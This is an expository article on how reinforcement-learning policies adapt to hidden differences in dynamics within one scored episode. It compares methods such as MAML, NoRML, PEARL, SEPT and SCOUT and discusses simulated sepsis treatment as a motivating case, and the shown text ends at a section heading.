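# Adapting a Reinforcement-Learning Policy to New Dynamics Within a Single Episode

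## Policies, episodes and hidden differences in dynamics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the program's behaviour to maximise the total reward. It produces a policy, a rule that turns an observed situation into an action. Researchers have trained policies to play video games, make robots walk and, in simulation, choose drugs for patients. A policy often does worse when the system it controls responds differently from the one it was trained on, for example because a robot is carrying a load or a patient reacts unusually to a drug. Single-episode adaptation is the problem of coping with such a difference within one run, without rehearsal or further training, when every step counts towards the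 score.

### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. CartPole, a standard test problem, illustrates its parts. In CartPole, a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. The state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, here by the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action $a$ is the push. The dynamics $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function gives, for instance, one point for every step on which the pole stays up. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

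An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as the pole falling or the clock running out. Its return is the sum of its rewards,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the last step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a late reward counts than an early one. Chance enters through the dynamics, so the aim is the highest expected return. For a single process of this kind, as Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, point out, a policy that reads only the current state is good enough. That stops being true once the dynamics can differ from run to run.

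### Families that share everything except their dynamics

Quite small differences matter. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) trained a standard algorithm on Pendulum, a toy problem long regarded as solved, and then varied one constant at a time between 0.1 and 2.2 times its normal value. Changing the range of starting angles made hardly any difference, but the policy did poorly on several variants that changed gravity, the pendulum's length or its speed limit. The researchers note that some of these variants may be harder for any policy.

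*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) formalizes such families. For example, someone who has swung several bats does not have to learn to swing a new one from scratch, because bats differ in a few properties, such as length and weight, that affect the swing in regular ways. All members of a family share states, actions and rewards, but their dynamics, $T_z(s' \mid s, a)$, depend on a hidden parameter $z$, a number or short list of numbers that the program cannot observe. Each instance (one bat, one robot, one patient) has a $z$ that is drawn from a probability distribution at the start and then stays fixed. The program is told when a new instance begins, but not which one it is.

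The contextual Markov decision process, introduced slightly later in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015), is a broader notion. A context $c$ determines the whole process, so rewards and starting states can vary as well as dynamics, and the program may or may not observe $c$. The paper's main example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, location and device. The hidden-parameter process is the special case in which only the dynamics vary and the context is hidden, except that Doshi-Velez and Konidaris also assume a distribution over $z$, which is needed to define the best expected return on a new instance. Hallak and colleagues assume no distribution over contexts, and even allow an adversary to choose the context.

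Holding $z$ fixed is a simplification, because the dynamics can change during an episode. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives the example of a robot that steps off a paved path onto grass, where friction jumps. It also separates conditions that the environment imposes from those that the robot's own behavior changes, such as battery charge and wear. *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) models the context as a random process that evolves from step to step. For a short episode, a fixed $z$ is often close enough, and most single-episode adaptation methods assume it.

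### Physical and learned parameters

Sometimes $z$ is a physical quantity, such as the mass of a pole or the friction of a floor. In other systems, nobody can list the quantities that make instances behave differently, so a learning procedure has to construct $z$ from recorded trajectories, the sequences of states and actions from earlier episodes. In *Single Episode Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Petersen and colleagues (2019) use the same symbol for both but acknowledge that the two differ in kind.

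A learned $z$ need not correspond to individual physical quantities, even in a simple system. In their CartPole experiment, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the pole's mass and length and gave their procedure the resulting trajectories, but not the mass or length values. In all five runs, the procedure inferred four factors. One described the average dynamics, another rose with both mass and length, and a third rose with mass alone. The fourth, which was the least stable, looked like a correction for nonlinear effects at extreme lengths. Feng and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumptions, a short stretch of observations determines the hidden context only up to an invertible transformation, which relabels the context without losing information. This doesn't harm control, because a policy can learn to respond to the relabelled value just as well. But a vector computed from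 observed transitions to stand in for $z$ (a dynamics estimate, from here on) may be meaningless to an engineer or a doctor even when it is useful to a policy.

### Why the past becomes useful

Given $z$, an instance is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the current state holds everything relevant. Without $z$, the program faces a partially observed problem, in which part of the true situation is hidden. Beck and colleagues represent the true situation as the identity of the process paired with the current state in it. The best policy for a partially observed problem depends on the history of observations, or on a summary that preserves what the history reveals. One such summary is a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of $z$.

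For example, suppose a program starts at square 0 of a corridor and the goal is at square 5, to the right. In half of the instances the action "right" moves the program right, and in the other half the controls are reversed. The policy reads only the current square and always takes the same action there. If it plays "right" at square 0, the program can reach the goal in the normal instances. In the reversed instances the program moves to square −1 and can never reach the goal, because it would have to pass back through square 0, where the same action moves it left again. If the policy plays "left" at square 0, the program can reach the goal only in the reversed instances.

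A policy that remembers a single transition can identify the instance by playing "right" and observing where it lands. It reaches the goal in five steps when the controls are normal and seven when they are reversed, while a policy given $z$ from the start needs five in both cases. The hidden difference therefore adds one step on average. In real systems, one transition is seldom enough to identify the instance. Yang and colleagues note that a transition may be compatible with several instances, whose differences show up only over a longer sequence.

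### Average, universal and oracle policies

An average policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is one policy trained over all instances that takes only the current state as input. Roboticists often produce one through domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's masses, frictions and other parameters during training so that the policy learns to tolerate the variation. A universal policy, $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, also takes a description of the dynamics as input, so it can act differently in the same state. It needs this description for each new instance. A universal policy given the true hidden parameter is called an oracle policy. Nobody can deploy it where $z$ is hidden, but experimenters can use it to estimate how much full knowledge of the dynamics improves performance.

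Benjamins and colleagues argue that for any two instances, either one policy is optimal for both, or there is at least one "conflict state", reachable in both, where the best action differs. A policy that cannot tell the instances apart must choose the wrong action in a conflict state in one of them. An optimal policy is therefore guaranteed to exist only among policies that have access to the context.

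That theorem concerns which policies exist, and training may not find them. When the same group gave their policies the context as an extra input, a simulated walker in fluid of varying viscosity learned faster and reached higher final performance, while mean performance on Pendulum hardly changed. How the network uses the context also matters. In *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant numbers to the context in CartPole and changed their values between training and testing. A network that concatenated state and context did much worse with 20 such numbers than a network that used the context to generate some of its weights did with 100. Even an oracle policy does not set a strict upper limit on performance. On a simulated HIV treatment problem with 12 hidden parameters, Yang and colleagues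 found that their oracle performed within the margin of error of the average policy, perhaps because it had seen too few examples of so many parameters in training.

### When one rule of action will do

An average policy loses more return when the best action varies more across instances. Suppose that in a certain state the best action for an instance is a number $a^*(z)$, and that playing $a$ instead lowers the return by $k(a - a^*(z))^2$. The best single action is then the mean of $a^*(z)$ over the family, and the expected loss is $k$ times the variance of $a^*(z)$. If heavier robots need slightly more force than lighter ones, the variance is small and so is the loss. If half of the instances need $+1$ and half need $-1$, the mean is 0, so the policy stands still, which is wrong for every instance.

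Beukman and colleagues prove a version of this for movement in open space, where instances differ in the location of a goal and the episode ends on reaching it. With $N$ goals far apart, a deterministic average policy has to visit them one after another, and from some starting point it obtains at most a fraction

$$\frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{1-\gamma^{N d}}{1-\gamma^{d}}$$

of the optimal return, where $d$ is the number of steps between the two closest goals. The fraction approaches $1/N$ as the goals move apart. When the goals all overlap, the policy can head for the region they share and keep at least $\gamma^{\tau}$ of the optimum, $\tau$ being the number of steps it takes to cross a goal's radius. With $\gamma = 0.9$, two goals 20 steps apart cap the average policy at 56 per cent, whereas overlapping goals with a radius of two steps leave it at least 81 per cent.

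Their proof varies the goals and keeps the dynamics fixed. To apply it to varying dynamics, they rotate the frame of reference, so that one fixed goal under rotated controls looks like several goals under normal controls. This works for the environment but less well for the policy. If the policy reads the original coordinates, its position after a step or two differs between instances, and in open space it can exploit that difference. The percentages are best read as an illustration.

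The same group's experiment does vary the dynamics. The task is to hold a number $x$ near zero when each step changes it by an amount proportional to $c \cdot a$. The group trained on four values of $c$ (−5, −1, 1 and 5) and tested on 201 values between −10 and 10. The average policy failed to generalise, as it did for Yang and colleagues in a 2D navigation task with reversed controls. Whether an average policy works depends on how the best action varies with $z$, and smooth dynamics are only a rough guide to that. Yang and colleagues sort their test problems by whether the dynamics depend on $z$ continuously or with jumps, and expect average policies to work better in the continuous ones. But in the experiment above, the dynamics are continuous in $c$ and the correct action still changes sign as $c$ passes through zero.

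In CartPole, by contrast, a pole falling to the left calls for a push to the left whatever its mass and length, so Doshi-Velez and Konidaris treat the optimal policy as the same for every instance. They contrast it with Acrobot, a double pendulum that must be swung upright, where a policy learned for one pair of masses generally does badly on another. Yet Benjamins and colleagues found a gap on CartPole between a general policy trained on 64 pole lengths and specialists trained on one length each. The general policy scored at least 30 points lower and finished around 40 per cent fewer episodes. If the best action is the same for every length, that gap comes from the difficulty of learning on 64 variants at once, and knowing $z$ would not necessarily close it. A shortfall against specialists is therefore weak evidence that a policy needs to identify its instance.

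### Training on many instances

Everything a policy can do within one episode comes from the instances it was trained on. Yang and colleagues allow these instances to come from either a simulator that can produce new ones on demand or past records with the boundaries between instances marked. Their method requires knowing which records come from the same instance, but never the values of $z$.

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris show why the separation matters. Slightly simplified, their model predicts the change in the state as

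$$\Delta s \approx f_1(s,a) + w_2 f_2(s,a) + w_3 f_3(s,a) + \dots$$

All instances in the family share the functions $f$, which the program learns in advance from the pooled records. The weights $w$ are specific to each instance and serve as $z$. On a new instance, only the weights are unknown, and the program narrows them down with a short calculation after each observed transition.

The CartPole test used 50 observed transitions from each new instance. A model built from only those 50 predicted the change in the pole's angular velocity with a mean squared error of $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$. A model that pooled all the earlier records as though they came from one cart had an error of $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, and adding the 50 new transitions to the pool did not reduce it. The model that distinguished between instances had an error of $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, a sixth of the pooled model's.

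A universal policy depends on its training in the same way. It can interpolate between values of $z$ if it has trained on enough of them and the best action changes gradually, but if $z$ takes a handful of values with sharply different consequences, it must be trained on each one. Beukman and colleagues found that their context-reading network overfitted when the training range was too narrow, even though they gave it the true context every time.

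## What the single-episode constraint permits and forbids

Training on many instances prepares a policy for a new one, but how much this helps depends on what the policy is allowed to do in the new instance. Yang and colleagues introduced the single-episode constraint as a strict test because the adaptation methods they wanted to improve on relied on several episodes of practice in the new instance.

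### The constraint as an objective

Meta-reinforcement learning supplies the notation. In this branch of the field, researchers train a procedure for adapting a policy as well as the policy itself, so that the program can cope quickly with an instance it has never met. Beck and colleagues describe the program's contact with a new instance as a trial of $H$ episodes, numbered from 0. (Here $H$ counts episodes, not steps as in the formula for the return.) For a family whose members differ only in $z$, training maximises

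$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=K}^{H-1} G(\tau_i)\right]\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for everything that training fixes, $\tau_i$ is episode $i$ and $G(\tau_i)$ is its return. $K$ is the number of the first episode that counts. Episodes before it are free: the program may crash in every one of them at no cost to its score, as long as it does well afterwards. As Beck and colleagues note, a program trained with free episodes learns to take more risks while exploring.

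The single-episode constraint sets $K = 0$ and $H = 1$, which leaves

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[G(\tau_0)\right]\right].$$

Whether the program should identify the dynamics depends on both the number of free episodes, $K$, and the total number of episodes, $H$. Suppose that identifying the dynamics lowers the first episode's return by 3 points, and that knowing them adds 2 points in the rest of that episode and 4 in each later one. With only one episode, which is scored ($K = 0$, $H = 1$), the program should not identify them, because its return would fall by 1 point overall. With two scored episodes ($K = 0$, $H = 2$), identification raises the total return by 3 points. With one free episode and one scored ($K = 1$, $H = 2$), it raises the scored return by 4 points, and would still do so if it lowered the first episode's return by 300.

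Published evaluations often use the multi-episode versions. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes both. Some researchers add up the return over the first $k$ episodes, while others allow $k$ free episodes and score the next one. A good result on either measure is weak evidence about performance in the first episode, because a program trained this way may sacrifice return there to earn more later.

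The objective limits how much experience the program gets and determines which part of that experience counts. It doesn't restrict how the program adapts during the episode, what it can observe or how long it can compute.

### Four separate limits

Researchers often combine the single-episode constraint with frozen weights, no reward signal at test time, and little computing time, but each of these constraints can apply without the others.

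A frozen policy keeps its weights fixed after training, though its inputs and memory may change. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write such a policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$, where $\theta$ is the fixed weights, $o_t$ is the current observation and $C_t$ is a record of past interaction. The policy can adapt only through $C_t$. But $C_t$ may cover the current episode or many earlier ones, so a frozen policy may already have practiced on the same instance for a hundred episodes. Conversely, a program can retrain its own weights halfway through its only episode.

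A policy can be scored even if it receives no reward signal. For example, a patient's outcome determines how good a treatment policy was, even if the policy never observes the number that summarises that outcome. Yang and colleagues consider rewards that arrive very late, or that depend on physiological quantities that a simulator reports but a real patient's monitors do not. The same problem occurs in robotics, where engineers may reward a walking robot in the laboratory using a tracking system that it will not have outside.

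How much this limit matters depends on the method. If only the dynamics vary and the reward is a known function of observed states and actions, rewards carry no information about $z$ beyond what the transitions contain, so a method that estimates the dynamics from transitions loses nothing without rewards. A method that uses rewards to correct the policy, however, loses its only source of correction.

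Computing time matters more when a system needs faster decisions. Yang and colleagues tested a method by Killian and colleagues that learns a model of the dynamics with a Bayesian neural network (a network that represents uncertainty about its own weights) and trains a new policy on episodes simulated by that model. In the 2D navigation task, this method took about 2,600 seconds to get through a test episode of at most 50 steps, while Yang and colleagues' own method took 0.04 seconds. On the simulated HIV problem, the two methods took 1,400 seconds (about 23 minutes) and 0.6 seconds, respectively. A robot that must correct its balance many times a second can't wait that long, but a doctor who adjusts a prescription once a day could easily wait 23 minutes.

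The only constraint Yang and colleagues impose on every method they compare is the one-episode limit. Their own method, Single Episode Policy Transfer (SEPT), estimates the dynamics from the first few steps and passes the estimate to a universal policy. It also meets the other three constraints, since it needs no reward, no further training and hardly any computation. They present these as advantages where safety rules forbid retraining or rewards are unavailable. Of the competing methods, the Bayesian one retrained during the test episode, and the meta-learning method MAML received rewards and changed its weights.

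### Fine-tuning and MAML

Fine-tuning continues ordinary reinforcement learning on the new instance, starting from a trained policy, but it can take more experience than a single episode provides. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) report in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* that learning a task from scratch often requires millions of interactions. A good starting policy reduces that number, but Yang and colleagues' test episodes last at most 50 steps in 2D navigation and 200 in Acrobot.

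Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, tries to make fine-tuning fast. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, train the initial weights so that one or a few update steps produce a good policy on a new task. The program first runs one or more episodes with the initial weights $\theta$ and then computes

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t} r_{t'} - V(s_t).$$

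Moving the weights along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ makes action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. The advantage $A_t$ is the reward collected from step $t$ onwards minus $V(s_t)$, the amount normally expected from that state. The update therefore makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse.

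Without rewards, this update has nothing to work with. Suppose the program has taken five steps and treats every missing reward as zero. If it fits $V$ to the same five steps, $V$ is zero too, so every $A_t$ is zero and $\theta' = \theta$. If it keeps a $V$ learned in training, then $A_t = -V(s_t)$, which depends on the state but not on the action. The average of such a term over the policy's possible actions is

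$$-V(s_t)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = -V(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. The weights move, but only at random.

A short trajectory can also leave the program with no useful learning signal, even when it receives rewards. In CartPole, five steps with the pole still up all earn the same reward, so the rewards don't show which actions are better. When Yang and colleagues adapted MAML to the single-episode test, they allowed it one update on a trajectory as short as SEPT's, which was two steps long in 2D navigation. The informative reward in that task comes only at the goal, which MAML almost never reached.

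The transitions may already have revealed the dynamics by then, but MAML's formula doesn't use them directly. *NoRML* (Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2019) removed this weakness by replacing $A_t$ with a small learned network, $A_\psi(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Training still uses rewards to judge the adapted policy, and adjusts $\psi$ until the resulting updates help. On a new instance, the network needs only states and actions. This works if the change shows up in the transitions, a premise that *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes explicit when it restates the method.

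On a simulated running robot whose two hip controls might be swapped, NoRML adapted reasonably well after one practice episode, while MAML needed at least five to do about as well. Even NoRML doesn't meet the single-episode constraint, because its return is measured in the episode after the practice one.

The training objective also makes both methods a poor fit for the single-episode constraint. In its simplest form, MAML uses $K = 1$ and $H = 2$, so training optimizes the initial policy for the return it achieves after the update rather than before it. Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues observed that their initial policies tended to move erratically, which helps to gather information, while the adapted policies headed straight for the target. Under the single-episode constraint, the policy would be scored on that erratic first episode.

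One of their test problems shows that free practice episodes can hide how little practice a problem requires. A point must travel from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, but an unknown angle $\phi$ rotates every move. They collected 25 episodes per instance before updating the policy. But the rotation is deterministic and the same at every step, so the angle between the intended and actual moves reveals $\phi$ after one step. A policy with memory could make a tiny first move, measure $\phi$ and correct for it, losing about one step. Their policy needs practice episodes because its only input is the current position.

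### Methods that test one guess per episode

PEARL, the method of Rakelly and colleagues, leaves its weights alone on a new instance. An encoder network reads past transitions, including rewards, and turns them into a belief about a task description $z$. A universal policy then takes a sample of $z$ as input. Each transition $c_n$ contributes one Gaussian factor, and the encoder multiplies the factors:

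$$q(z \mid c_{1:N}) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \Psi(z \mid c_n).$$

If factor $n$ has variance $\sigma_n^2$, the product has variance $1/\sum_n \sigma_n^{-2}$, so the distribution narrows as transitions accumulate.

PEARL conflicts with the single-episode constraint because it updates only between episodes. It draws a value of $z$ from the prior, the distribution it holds before seeing any data, and acts on that value for an entire episode before updating the distribution and drawing again. Rakelly and colleagues chose this schedule because some values take many steps to test, and a program that keeps switching values may never complete the test. When there is only one episode, however, PEARL acts on its first value throughout.

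In the corridor from the previous section, that guess is wrong half the time. When it is wrong, the program moves away from the goal for the whole episode. It succeeds no more often than an average policy.

The method does not require the schedule. The encoder accepts any number of transitions, so the program could update its distribution after every step. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning (2026)* likewise describes leaving the policy's weights unchanged on a new task as a design choice. If only the dynamics vary within the task family, the designer could also drop rewards from the encoder's input. With both changes, the method would satisfy all four limits.

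### Robust training without adaptation

A policy trained by domain randomisation to do well on average satisfies every limit trivially because it doesn't adapt, so it needs no practice, reward, weight changes or extra computation after training. The same is true of stricter variants such as EPOpt's adversarial training, which concentrates on the instances where the policy does worst. Satisfying the limits doesn't guarantee that such a policy performs well.

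Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues compared NoRML with domain randomisation on two standard control problems. In a version of CartPole whose angle sensor had an unknown error of up to 10 degrees, the randomised policy failed to solve the task. On the running robot with possibly swapped controls, the randomised policy earned a return similar to NoRML's, but the robot's body rocked more.

The paper concludes from the CartPole result that the task requires adaptation. Its comparison supports this conclusion for policies that see only the current observation. It doesn't show that the program needs practice episodes, because it didn't include a policy that could remember earlier steps and work out the sensor's error during the episode.

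### "Zero-shot" and "single-life" reinforcement learning

"Zero-shot reinforcement learning" sounds like a name for the single-episode problem, but researchers use it for something else. As Grigsby and colleagues explain, it refers to programs called behaviour foundation models, which train without any reward and learn to pursue many possible objectives in one environment. The hidden quantity at test time is the reward. To find it, the program takes a dataset of states $s_i$ labelled with rewards $r_i$ and fits

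$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \left(r_i - \phi(s_i)^\top z\right)^2,$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a learned list of features of the state. It then runs a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z^*)$ with its weights frozen. The "zero" refers to further training, not to prior data. Grigsby and colleagues remark that the approach is by design unsuited to zero-shot generalisation in the usual sense, in which a policy must do well on its first attempt at a new task with no data from it.

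Fitting the reward also does not help with unfamiliar dynamics. When Grigsby and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to imitate recorded movements under varying wind and gravity, its joint-position error was 132.7, against 117.2 for a model trained without the variation. The model had averaged its actions over the different conditions. Adding a dynamics estimate computed from recent history reduced the error to 121.5. This estimate is separate from the zero-shot procedure and is the part relevant to single-episode adaptation. A more recent variant updates $z^*$ from the program's own experience as it acts, so readers can no longer tell what data a method needs from the "zero-shot" label alone.

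Single-life reinforcement learning, the subject of *You Only Live Once* (2022), is closer to the single-episode setting. It also gives the program only one run, with no resets to a starting state, but it removes the limit on weight updates, so the program can keep learning during that run.

The table compares the approaches in their usual form. SEPT, the recurrent policy, and the average policy all satisfy the four limits, though the average policy does so because it does not adapt.

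| Approach | One episode, all of it scored | Frozen weights | No reward needed at test time | Computing at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No, usually needs many episodes | No | No | Continued training |
| MAML | No, updates after practice episodes | No | No | One or a few update steps |
| NoRML | No, needs at least one practice episode | No | Yes | One update step |
| PEARL | No, updates between episodes | Yes | No | Little |
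| Average policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Zero-shot RL | No, needs a labelled dataset first | Yes | No | Fitting $z^*$ |
| Single-life RL | Yes | No | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |
| SEPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Recurrent policy trained for first-episode return | Yes | Yes | Yes, if trained without reward inputs | Little |

### Meta-learning can satisfy the constraint

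Discussions of single-episode adaptation often contrast it with meta-learning. NoRML, a meta-learning method, adapts without rewards, and other meta-learning methods adapt without gradient steps. Yang and colleagues write that meta-learning methods could in principle take one gradient step during a test episode but cannot adapt without dense rewards. That fairly describes MAML but is too broad for meta-learning in general.

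Meta-learning trains an adaptation procedure across many tasks for an objective the designer chooses. With $K = 0$ and $H = 1$, that objective is a high return in the first episode. One way to pursue it is to train a recurrent network on randomised instances. The network carries a memory from each step to the next, and the memory is reset before each episode. The widely used method RL² already trains recurrent policies with $K = 0$, usually over several episodes per instance, and reducing the trial to one episode makes it satisfy the constraint. It then differs from domain randomisation only in that its policy has a memory. SEPT is also a form of meta-learning in this sense, since it trains a procedure for inferring the dynamics and a policy that uses the result.

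A program should adapt from the same amount of data in training as it will have at test time. Rakelly and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier. If it will see five examples of a new category at test time, its designers should train it on sets of five. By the same reasoning, a program that will have one episode should train on trials of one episode. Yang and colleagues followed this rule when they tested MAML, limiting it to one short trajectory in both training and testing. Their comparison therefore avoids a mismatch, though MAML still lacks most of the data it was designed to use.

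A frozen policy gives up the chance to recover on an instance unlike anything in training. Beck and colleagues point out that MAML's update is a general learning rule, which under certain conditions can learn any task from its starting point, including tasks outside the training distribution. A recurrent policy trained on a narrow family of tasks may fail on such tasks and keep failing. But MAML's update may need thousands of episodes to learn one of them, so this ability is of little use to a program that only ever has one episode.

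### A chronic patient seen every day

For Yang and colleagues, an episode is a patient's entire stay in hospital. Treatment for a chronic illness has no such natural end. If each day were a separate episode, a policy would have hundreds of episodes with the same patient, and the single-episode constraint would seem not to apply.

Whether days are episodes depends on what happens overnight. In Beck and colleagues' definition, each new episode begins from a freshly drawn starting state. A patient doesn't start afresh each morning, because yesterday's dose may still be in the blood and last month's damage may be permanent. The days are therefore steps in one long episode, and the constraint applies in full. If the body returns to much the same state each night, the days come closer to separate episodes of one instance. Every day still counts, so $K$ remains 0 and only $H$ grows.

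The constraint matters less in a longer episode, as long as early mistakes do no lasting harm. Suppose rewards are about equally large at every step of a very long episode. The first $m$ steps then make up a fraction $1 - \gamma^m$ of the discounted total. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and eight steps spent learning about the patient, the values Yang and colleagues used for HIV, the fraction is about 8 per cent. Wasting those steps completely would lose no more than that fraction of the total. But if one of them causes an irreversible injury, the loss extends to all later steps.

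### A robot that may try again

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, study robots that handle objects with hidden physical properties, such as a bar whose weight is unevenly distributed. Their method, SCOUT, keeps a vector $q$ that represents the robot's belief about the object. One network uses $q$ to choose an action and another uses it to predict what the action will do. After each attempt, the program compares the prediction with the outcome and adjusts $q$ by a few gradient steps to reduce the error:

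$$q \leftarrow q - \alpha \,\nabla_q \,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\| f(q, a_t, o_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \right\|^2 .$$

Here $f$ predicts the outcome of attempt $t$, $E$ encodes the actual outcome, and $T$ is the number of attempts so far. If the bar tips to the left, the error contains information about where the weight lies that a report of failure alone would lack.

SCOUT uses no reward at test time. It runs an optimiser only on $q$ and keeps all network weights frozen, so it is a frozen policy by the definition used here. The optimisation seems worth its computing time, because SCOUT needed fewer attempts than a version that instead fed the history of attempts into the network.

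SCOUT had the lowest average number of attempts before success on all five simulated tasks, measured over 400 runs on each. ISE, an earlier method that plans with generated video, averaged 7.7 attempts at sliding a brick with unknown friction and 2.3 at opening a box.

Whether this is a single-episode problem depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If the object stays within reach and the robot tries again, the whole sequence is one episode, and each attempt is a step with a reward of −1. Minimising the number of attempts then maximises the episode's return, and SCOUT satisfies the constraint. If a failed grasp drops and breaks the object, each attempt is a separate episode and only the first one matters.

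The average number of attempts is a poor measure when a failed attempt can break the object. Suppose one method always succeeds on its third attempt, while another succeeds on its first attempt half the time and on its fifth otherwise. Both average three attempts, but if the first failure breaks the object, the first method never succeeds and the second succeeds half the time. SCOUT updates its belief only after seeing an outcome, so its first attempt depends entirely on the starting belief it learned in training. Li and colleagues train the policy to imitate correct actions given a history of attempts, many of them random. This teaches the policy to use evidence, but it does not directly favor a first attempt that is safe or informative.

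### Weight updates during the episode

Changing the weights partway through the only episode is compatible with $K = 0$ and $H = 1$. The Bayesian method in Yang and colleagues' comparison did this, updating its model and training its policy every 10 steps of the real episode. Someone who wants to forbid such changes has to add the frozen-weights limit separately and give a reason, such as a regulator's requirement that the deployed system be the one it approved.

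Freezing the weights does not lower the best return that is possible in principle if the network has enough memory and capacity, although training may fail to find a network that achieves it. Beck and colleagues treat an adaptation procedure and the policy it adjusts as a single mapping from the history so far to the next action. A program that rewrites its weights after 20 steps is one such mapping, and a frozen network that remembers those 20 steps can represent the same one.

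The choice between freezing and retraining the weights matters more for practical control of the system. Resetting $q$ to its starting value restores SCOUT's original policy, and the SCOUT paper notes that the robot runs no risk of losing skills it already has. A program that retrains its weights has no such guarantee unless it keeps a copy of the original ones. A frozen policy with memory can still behave unpredictably, because it can encounter a history that nobody tested.

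## Why medicine and similar settings impose the constraint

Yang and colleagues use precision medicine to motivate the single-episode constraint. Their argument has five premises:

- Patients respond differently to the same treatment, in ways that doctors cannot predict beforehand but can see soon after treatment starts.
- A patient goes through an illness once, and some harms are irreversible.
- Retraining a policy on the patient is unsafe or against the rules.
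- The reward arrives late, or nobody can measure it at the bedside.
- Simulators or medical records cover the ways in which patients differ.

Only the claim about irreversible illness supports the one-episode limit. The claim about retraining supports keeping the weights frozen, and the claim about rewards supports methods that adapt without rewards. Differences that are visible early make adaptation worth attempting, and adequate training data make it possible. A disease can therefore require adaptation within one episode without requiring frozen weights or adaptation without rewards.

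### Patients who respond differently

The medical example is sepsis, in which the immune response to an infection damages the body's own tissues. Between 28 and 50 per cent of patients die. Trials of drugs that act on cytokines, the proteins that regulate the immune response, have enrolled more than 30,000 patients without finding a cure, according to *Precision medicine as a control problem* (Petersen, Yang and colleagues, 2018).

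Yang and colleagues write that doctors cannot predict a sepsis patient's response before treatment, but that blood measurements reveal differences very soon afterwards. For the second claim they cite a simulation study, *Examining the controllability of sepsis using genetic algorithms on an agent-based model* (Cockrell and An, 2018). In the simulation, thousands of simple artificial cells follow rules and exchange signals on a surface representing the lining of the blood vessels. Five numbers define a type of patient: the size of the injury, the microbe's invasiveness, its toxicity, the toxicity of the surroundings and the patient's resilience. A patient dies when damage exceeds 80 per cent.

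Cockrell and An used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates found so far, to search for a treatment plan. Each plan had up to eight stages of about 12 hours, and each stage raised or lowered the production of 12 signals. For the type of patient they trained on, the best plan reduced the risk of death from 82 to 16 per cent.

Cockrell and An then followed one simulated patient for whom the plan failed. After three stages, this patient had responded unusually strongly to stimulation of GCSF, a signal that increases the number of white blood cells called neutrophils. The later stages, which suited a typical patient, made this one's inflammation worse. They paused the simulation, searched again from that point and found five new stages that reduced the risk of death from 75 to 8 per cent.

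This is good evidence that treatment should respond to the patient, but it doesn't establish that the differences show very early. They were observed after three of the eight stages, or about 36 hours of treatment, whereas Yang and colleagues aim to identify the dynamics within a small fraction of the episode, such as 5 per cent. Cockrell and An weren't looking for the earliest detectable sign, so a probe designed for that purpose might find one sooner.

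A deeper problem with using this patient as an example of hidden dynamics is that Cockrell and An attribute such failures mainly to chance. When they ran the simulation 100 times with the same five numbers, 82 patients died and 18 recovered. They point out that even genetically identical mice respond differently to the same disturbance.

The right policy depends on whether a patient's poor response to a drug came from a fixed hidden parameter or from bad luck. When the cause is a lasting sensitivity to the drug, the first response helps to predict the second. Bad luck matters only because of the condition it leaves the patient in, and a policy can respond to that condition without estimating any parameter. For example, a surplus of neutrophils is part of the patient's current state, and a blood test can detect it.

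The distinction isn't perfectly clean, because blood measurements give totals and do not show where in the body the cells and signals are. A history of measurements might reveal something about these locations, but they are a hidden state that keeps changing, unlike the fixed $z$ that most single-episode methods estimate.

### Simulated sepsis without a dynamics estimate

Petersen and colleagues used the same simulation to train a reinforcement-learning policy. Their study shares three authors with the paper that introduced SEPT. Its results cast some doubt on the argument that sepsis requires a dynamics estimate.

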